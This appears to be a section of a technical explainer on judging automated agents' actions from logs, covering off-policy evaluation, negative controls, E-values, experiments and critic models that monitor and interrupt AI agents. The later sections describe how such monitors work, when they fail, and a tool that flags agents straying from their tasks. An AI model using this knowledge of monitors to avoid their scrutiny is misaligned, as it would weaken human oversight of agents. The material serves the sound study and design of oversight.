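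The task is easier if a program made the past decisions. If an automatic tool decided when to restart services using only logged measurements, its code shows exactly which variables to adjust for. Someone would still have to update the graph whenever the tool's rules changed, and check that people hadn't overridden the tool for their own reasons.

Language models could draft a causal graph, but some of their mistakes could bias the estimated effect. *CausalReasoningBenchmark* (Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis, 2026) tested GPT-5.3 on 174 causal questions with real datasets, mostly from published political science research. The model chose the right general method for 81% of the questions but specified the whole analysis correctly for only 38%. Some of the errors were only wrong labels for the kind of effect, but in 42 cases the model left out variables that it needed to adjust for.

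*From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) tested 12 models on pairs of variables from six published causal graphs. When the proposed cause was actually the effect, the models still accepted the proposed direction in 36% of cases. When one variable affected the other only indirectly, they wrongly reported a direct effect in 40% of cases. In over four-fifths of these mistakes, they put their certainty at 80% or more. A model's confidence therefore doesn't justify leaving a possible common cause out of the graph.

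Omitting a cause can do a lot of damage, so a cautious company would include a two-headed arrow between action and outcome unless someone could document how the past actions were chosen. For most logs of human decisions, CIVeX would then rarely approve an action from the log alone. It would mainly sort proposed actions into those the company could safely try out and those it should leave to a person.

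## What can be done when the logs cannot settle the effect?

A company whose restart log omits severity has options besides trusting the log or giving up restarts. The easiest is to check whether chance decided some of the past actions, because the results of those actions would be almost as useful as an experiment's.

### Randomness already in the logs

Many programs routinely make random choices, such as which server should handle a request. Lecuyer, Lockerman and colleagues (2017), in *Harvesting Randomness to Optimize Distributed Systems*, argue that cloud companies waste this randomness because they rarely use the results to improve their systems. Choices made without random numbers can serve the same purpose if whatever determined them had nothing to do with the case being handled.

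Off-policy evaluation uses such a log to estimate how a different policy would have performed. For each decision t, the analyst needs the situation x_t, the action a_t, the result y_t and the probability q_t with which the system chose that action. The standard method, inverse propensity weighting, estimates the average result of a new policy π as

V(π) = (1/N) · Σ_t 1[π(x_t) = a_t] · y_t / q_t

N is the number of decisions, and the bracket equals 1 if the new policy would have taken the logged action and 0 otherwise. Dividing by q_t makes up for the cases in which the system acted differently. An action that the system chose with probability 0.2 counts five times, because the system chose a different action in about four out of five similar cases.

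Suppose a program produced the restart log by drawing lots. It restarted each mild incident with probability 0.8 and each severe one with probability 0.2, and it logged the probability of each action but not the severity. Of the restarted services that recovered, 320 had a logged probability of 0.8 and 30 had one of 0.2. Of the services that recovered without a restart, 90 had a logged probability of 0.2 and 160 had one of 0.8. The estimates are:

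Restart everything: (320/0.8 + 30/0.2) / 1,000 = 55%

Restart nothing: (90/0.2 + 160/0.8) / 1,000 = 65%

These rates are correct even though the log has no column for severity. The analyst needs only the probabilities to account for how severity influenced the program's choices.

If a program didn't log the probability of each action it could have chosen, Lecuyer and colleagues suggest working the probabilities out from its code or estimating them from the log by regression. Regression is risky when the log leaves out something that affected those choices. If severity were missing, for example, the regression would set every probability to 0.5, because half of all incidents led to a restart, and the result would be the misleading 70% and 50%.

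People rarely choose actions at random, but changes to a system can have a similar effect. *Effective Evaluation using Logged Bandit Feedback from Multiple Loggers* (2017) describes a proposal to use the randomness created when a company replaces one policy with another. If a new version of a restart tool treats some incidents differently, similar incidents before and after the change show the results of both actions, provided that nothing else changed at the same time.

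Like backdoor adjustment, inverse propensity weighting requires overlap. *Sayer* (Lécuyer, Kim and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from Microsoft's Azure cloud, where a program decides how many minutes to wait for an unresponsive machine before rebooting it. If the program never waits longer than three minutes, its log can't show what a four-minute wait would achieve. In a test with production data, an estimate of a new policy's cost was 9% off because the log contained too little information about longer waits, and more data did not reduce the error.

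Small probabilities also cause trouble. One recovery after an action with a probability of 1% counts 100 times, so a few lucky cases can change the whole estimate. According to Lecuyer and colleagues, the margin of error when evaluating K policies at once is proportional to

√(log(K/δ) / (ε · N))

where ε is the smallest probability of any action and δ is the accepted risk of error. Doubling ε halves the amount of data needed, while adding more policies to the comparison costs very little.

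The researchers tested the method on Azure's reboot decisions. Azure always waited ten minutes before rebooting at the time, so its data also showed what would have happened with any shorter wait. This let the researchers hide most of the data, apply the formula to the rest and compare the estimate with the true result. With 3,500 records, the median error was 8%.

The method did much worse at evaluating rules for distributing requests among servers and for deciding what to keep in a cache. The formula treats decisions as independent, but a server that responds quickly when it gets a tenth of the requests may be slow when it gets all of them.

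### Testing the estimate for hidden causes

When people chose the actions and nobody knows how, an analyst can still test whether the estimate looks biased, for example with a negative control, such as an outcome that the action can't have affected but the suspected confounder would have. In *Negative controls and how to use them*, Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026) say both conditions are necessary, because an outcome unrelated to the confounder wouldn't show whether it had biased the estimate.

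Suppose monitoring data show which services were still answering some requests just before the operator decided whether to restart them. A later restart can't have influenced that. If 90% of services with mild incidents and 50% of those with severe ones were still answering, the share still answering is 82% among services that operators then restarted and 58% among the others. The 24-point gap shows that the two groups differed before any restart.

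An action can also be a negative control. Marking a ticket as routine doesn't repair the service, so if services whose tickets are marked routine recover more often, something else must explain the difference.

*Double Negative Control Inference in Test-Negative Design Studies of Vaccine Effectiveness* describes a study of older people in which those vaccinated against flu went to hospital less often. The difference was almost the same before the flu season as during it. A vaccine can't prevent flu that isn't yet circulating, so the vaccinated people were probably healthier to begin with.

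Negative controls can also produce misleading results. *Negative controls: Concepts and caveats* warns that measurement errors or the selection of records can produce a gap without any confounding, and that two opposite biases can cancel out and hide confounding that is present. Bots and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which results will count as a sign of bias. Under further assumptions, a control outcome and a control action can be used together to correct the estimate, much like the two proxies in the dosing example.

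Sensitivity analysis asks how strong a hidden cause would have to be to explain the estimate away. Let RR be the risk ratio, which is the probability of the outcome with the action divided by the probability without it. Two further ratios describe the hidden cause. RR_EU is how many times more common some level of it is in one group than in the other, and RR_UD is how many times more likely the outcome is at one level of it than at another. Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, prove that such a cause can reduce an observed risk ratio by at most a factor of

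B = (RR_EU · RR_UD) / (RR_EU + RR_UD − 1)

If both ratios are equal, B reaches RR when each of them is

E-value = RR + √(RR · (RR − 1))

VanderWeele and Ding (2017) named this number the E-value in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*. For RR = 2, it is 2 + √2 = 3.41, so a hidden cause could explain away a doubling of the outcome's risk if it had a risk ratio of 3.41 with both the action and the outcome. If one of these associations were weaker, the other would have to be stronger. For a risk ratio below 1, the analyst first takes its inverse.

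In the restart log, RR is 0.70/0.50 = 1.4, which gives an E-value of 2.15. VanderWeele and Ding recommend also calculating the E-value for the end of the confidence interval nearest to 1, which here is about 1.26 and gives 1.83. Severity's associations with restarting and with recovery are both stronger than these E-values. Mild incidents are four times as common among restarted services as among the others, and among restarted services they are 2.67 times as likely as severe incidents to end in recovery. These ratios give a B of 1.88, which is more than enough to turn an apparent benefit of 1.4 into harm.

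An analyst without the severity data can't do that last calculation, but can ask operators whether they know of anything that doubles the chance of both a restart and a recovery. *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values* recommends naming specific possible causes and comparing the E-value with the strength of the causes already in the data.

A hidden cause can explain an estimate even when its p-value is tiny. VanderWeele and Ding cite a study in which breastfeeding was associated with a lower risk of childhood leukaemia, with a risk ratio of 0.80 and a p-value below 0.001, but the E-value was only 1.8. In another study, infants fed only formula were 3.9 times as likely to die of respiratory infections as infants who were only breastfed, and the E-value was 7.2. A large E-value makes a causal effect more believable, but it doesn't rule out a very strong hidden cause.

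### Experiments, staged releases and switchbacks

If the estimate remains doubtful, the company needs new data. The simplest experiment is a randomised trial. In each incident where engineers would accept either decision, the company chooses at random whether to restart the service. Severity then can't influence the choice, even if nobody measures it. If the true recovery rates are 55% and 65%, a trial needs about 750 incidents to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

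Trials take time, and running several at once leaves fewer cases for each. Lecuyer and colleagues report that a typical experiment at Microsoft's search engine Bing lasts two weeks, partly to allow for daily and weekly patterns, and that all simultaneous tests share the same traffic. An agent can use its cases more efficiently by randomising individual decisions and logging the probability of each action it chose. An analyst can then use inverse propensity weighting to compare many policies on the same data.

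Companies often introduce changes through a staged release, which starts with a small share of machines or customers and expands if nothing goes wrong. This limits the damage, but it doesn't measure the effect if engineers choose where to start. In the earlier server example, if the new software version has no effect on speed, about 89% of servers with newer hardware are fast whichever version they run. Engineers who try the new version on those servers first will find that about 89% are fast, compared with 50% of all servers before the release, and may well conclude that the new version improved speed.

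Results from customers who volunteer for early access can also mislead a company, because these customers may be more skilled or more patient than others. The company can avoid this by choosing the machines or customers for each stage of the rollout at random and comparing them, over the same period, with those still waiting. If it wants to start with low-risk customers, it can randomise among them, but the result then applies only to customers like them.

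Even a perfectly randomised trial can mislead when the cases affect one another. Suppose a data centre gives a random half of its computing jobs priority, and those jobs finish in half the time the others take. They may be faster only because the other jobs wait longer, in which case giving every job priority would achieve nothing.

A switchback test avoids this by applying one policy to the whole system at a time. The company divides the test into periods, randomly picks a policy for each, and compares the average results under the two policies. Effects can carry over, for example when a queue from one period delays jobs in the next, so analysts often ignore the first part of each period. Switchback tests also take a long time to gather enough data. Two weeks of four-hour periods provide only 84 observations, even if the system handles millions of jobs.

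### When an action is too risky to try

An experiment is unacceptable if a single bad result could do serious, irreversible damage. For example, a trial to measure how often deleting storage volumes destroys needed data would have to destroy some of that data. CIVeX, the verifier described in the last section, recommends experiments only for actions that are reversible and affordable.

Engineers can sometimes replace an irreversible action with a reversible one. For example, they can disconnect a volume for a week and delete it only if nothing breaks. They can also try the deletion on a copy of the system, although the copy may not reproduce everything that depends on the volume. Otherwise, the agent has to leave the decision to a person or take no action. *AgentTether* (2026) monitors agents for signs that they are straying from their tasks. It is most sensitive to these signs when the next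 action is destructive, and least sensitive when the agent is only gathering information.

Abstaining can also do harm. In the dosing example, if a hospital withheld the treatment because its effect was unclear from the records, 65% of patients would survive instead of 77.5%, or 125 more deaths per 1,000 patients. In the restart example, doing nothing is the better choice. An agent can't tell from the logs alone which of these situations it is in, so doing nothing isn't a safe default. Doing nothing does let an agent act later, since an agent that leaves a volume alone today can still delete it tomorrow.

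### When a safeguard does harm

A safeguard that interrupts an agent is also an intervention, and it can cause a task to fail that would otherwise have succeeded. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) studies a common design in which a second model, called a critic, predicts whether an agent is about to fail. The main finding is that a critic that predicts failures accurately may still not be effective at preventing them.

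Let p be the share of tasks that fail without the critic. Let r be the share of those failures that the critic's interventions turn into successes, and d the share of would-be successes that they turn into failures. The change in the success rate is

Δ = p · r − (1 − p) · d

This is positive if p · r > d − p · d, or p · (r + d) > d. The critic therefore helps only if

p > d / (r + d)

If a critic rescues 40% of the tasks that would fail (r = 0.4) and ruins 20% of those that would succeed (d = 0.2), it helps only when the agent would fail more than 0.2/0.6, or one third, of its tasks. If 20 of 100 tasks would fail, the critic rescues 8 and ruins 16, for a net loss of 8. If 50 would fail, it rescues 20 and ruins 10, for a net gain of 10. A critic that helps an unreliable agent can therefore harm a reliable one.

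Vasudev and colleagues trained a small language model as the critic, and it distinguished failing from successful runs with an AUROC (the same measure as AUC) of 0.94. When it predicted failure, the software either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning to the agent's input. The researchers tested both responses, each with and without an adjustment for the critic's overconfidence. The table compares success rates without the critic and with the best of the four variants:

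| Agent | HotPotQA (questions) | GAIA (assistant tasks) | ALFWorld (simulated chores) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% → 54.7% | 18.9% → 14.5% | 5.8% → 8.6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% → 70.3% | 34.4% → 31.1% | 14.7% → 15.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% → 38.5% | 46.7% → 16.7% | 16.1% → 16.6% |

On HotPotQA, where the agents usually succeeded, the best variant left the success rate unchanged or lowered it by up to 26 percentage points. On GAIA, even the best variant lowered MiniMax-M2.1's success rate by 30 points. The critic helped only on ALFWorld, where the agents nearly always failed, and it raised success there by up to 2.8 points.

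The researchers propose a pilot to estimate p, r and d before deploying a critic. In 50 ALFWorld tasks, Qwen-3-8B failed 89% of the time, r was about 12% and d about 56%. The failure rate was above the threshold of 0.56/0.68, or 82%, so the pilot result supported using the critic. The full test of 202 tasks confirmed a gain, with the best variant improving by 2.8 points (p-value 0.014). But only about five of the 50 pilot tasks succeeded without the critic in each run, so the estimate of d is very uncertain, and the failure rate was only slightly above the threshold. On the other two benchmarks, the paper's counts of rescued and ruined tasks also don't match its success rates. The counts imply that two of the three agents gained from the critic, although neither did.

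On HotPotQA, the critic did harm by interrupting in the first two steps, when the agent already had the right answer. Asked for a Cantonese slang term for Westerners, Qwen-3-8B immediately gave the correct "Gweilo". With the critic, it reconsidered three times and answered in Chinese characters instead of the English spelling. MiniMax-M2.1 gave no answer in 46.1% of cases with the critic, compared with 3.3% without it.

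Better predictions wouldn't have helped much. Qwen-3-8B succeeded on 49% of HotPotQA tasks when the software interrupted it at random, as often as the critic did, and on 51% with the critic at its usual setting. If the software had intervened only in runs that would otherwise fail, the success rate would have risen by 4 to 8 points. Running each task twice and always picking the better result would have raised it by 7 to 11 points.

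The critic selects runs by baseline risk, not by how much an intervention would help. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) illustrates the difference with a hypothetical coding agent that solves 90% of easy problems and 10% of hard ones, with equal numbers of each. An alarm that flags only the hard problems catches 90% of failures, but a second attempt would fix only 10% of those. The alarm misses the failures on easy problems, 90% of which a second attempt would fix.

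Shi and Assunção tested seven language models on 500 software problems. They compared failure predictors that read an agent's work in progress with a score based only on how many other models had failed the same problem. The score reached an AUROC of 0.92, compared with about 0.62 for the predictors. Once the researchers accounted for the problem's difficulty and the model's ability, reading the work did not measurably improve the predictions.

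An alarm can still save money by stopping unpromising runs. According to *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026), a system that restarts such runs cut token use by 14.6% to 20.4%. Shi and Assunção note that restarting raised its success rate by only 0.2 points.

Sometimes the best response is to wait, because agents can recover from their own errors. *When to Intervene?* (2026) tries to predict whether an error will resolve itself. In *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) measure what an intervention does. They saved the exact state of a simulated household task and continued it twice, once with a "refresh" that requests a current observation from the environment and once without. Unlike a live service, a simulator can show both outcomes for the same case.

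Among 93 tasks that the agent would otherwise have completed, an immediate refresh when nothing was wrong lowered success by 6.45 points. When the agent had received outdated information, refreshing tended to help, but it still ruined some tasks. Xiao and colleagues used the paired results to train a program that predicts the chance of success without a refresh (p₀) and with one (p₁). It calculates

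u = (1 − p₀) · p₁ − λ · p₀ · (1 − p₁)

and refreshes only if u is at least zero and an error and a failure both seem likely enough. With λ = 1, u is simply p₁ − p₀. The researchers chose λ = 2 to give more weight to possible harm. If a refresh would raise the chance of success from 60% to 70%, u is 0.28 − 2 · 0.18 = −0.08, so the program leaves the agent alone despite the expected gain.

In 300 new runs, the program raised success from 70.33% to 73.33%. It rescued 11 tasks, ruined 2, and never interrupted an agent that had correct information. A simpler detector, which refreshed whenever the information looked wrong, raised success by 2.00 points while refreshing about as often as the program. The difference between the two is small enough to be chance, so the experiment supports selective intervention more strongly than it supports this particular program.

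### Keeping later logs informative

Whatever a company decides, it can make its next log more useful by having the agent record, before each action, the effect it expects and not just the outcome. In the restart example, the expected effect would be a gain of 20 percentage points. But an agent that restarts every service can't check this forecast, because its log has no services that were left alone to compare against.

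A randomised holdout, a small random share of cases in which the agent doesn't act, shows what would have happened without the agent's action. With 1,000 incidents a month and a 5% holdout, the agent leaves 50 services alone, and about 65% of them will recover. The estimated effect of restarting is then −10 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −24 to +4. One month is enough to reject the expected gain of 20 points, though not to prove harm. After a year, the interval would run from about −14 to −6.

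If restarts really raised recovery by 20 points, this holdout would result in about 10 fewer recoveries a month. Where withholding an action could be dangerous, the company can limit the holdout to cases where engineers would accept either choice, but it then learns nothing about the action's effect in other cases. A permanent holdout also prevents the retraining loops described earlier, because each new log still contains cases where nobody acted on the prediction.

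Azure's reboot program waited the full ten minutes in 35% of its decisions when Lécuyer and colleagues described it in their *Sayer* paper. From each of these waits, Azure can tell what any shorter wait would have achieved, so it can use the log to evaluate policies it has never tried. In most other systems, each decision shows the result of only one action. *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (2010) notes that with K equally likely actions, its evaluation method uses only one record in K.

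The company also has to decide how to divide its random choices among the actions. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Douglas, Persson and Provost, 2026) shows that favouring actions with high rewards makes estimates less noisy but risks leaving too little data about actions that a later policy might take. Each record should include the probability with which the action was chosen. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) suggests it can also include the time, the policy in use and the probabilities of all the available actions.

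Safeguards also need a holdout. If the software ignores a random 5% of a critic's alarms, engineers can compare the outcomes of those tasks with the outcomes of the tasks it interrupts. They can then switch the critic off if the agent has improved so much that interruptions now cause more failures than they prevent.
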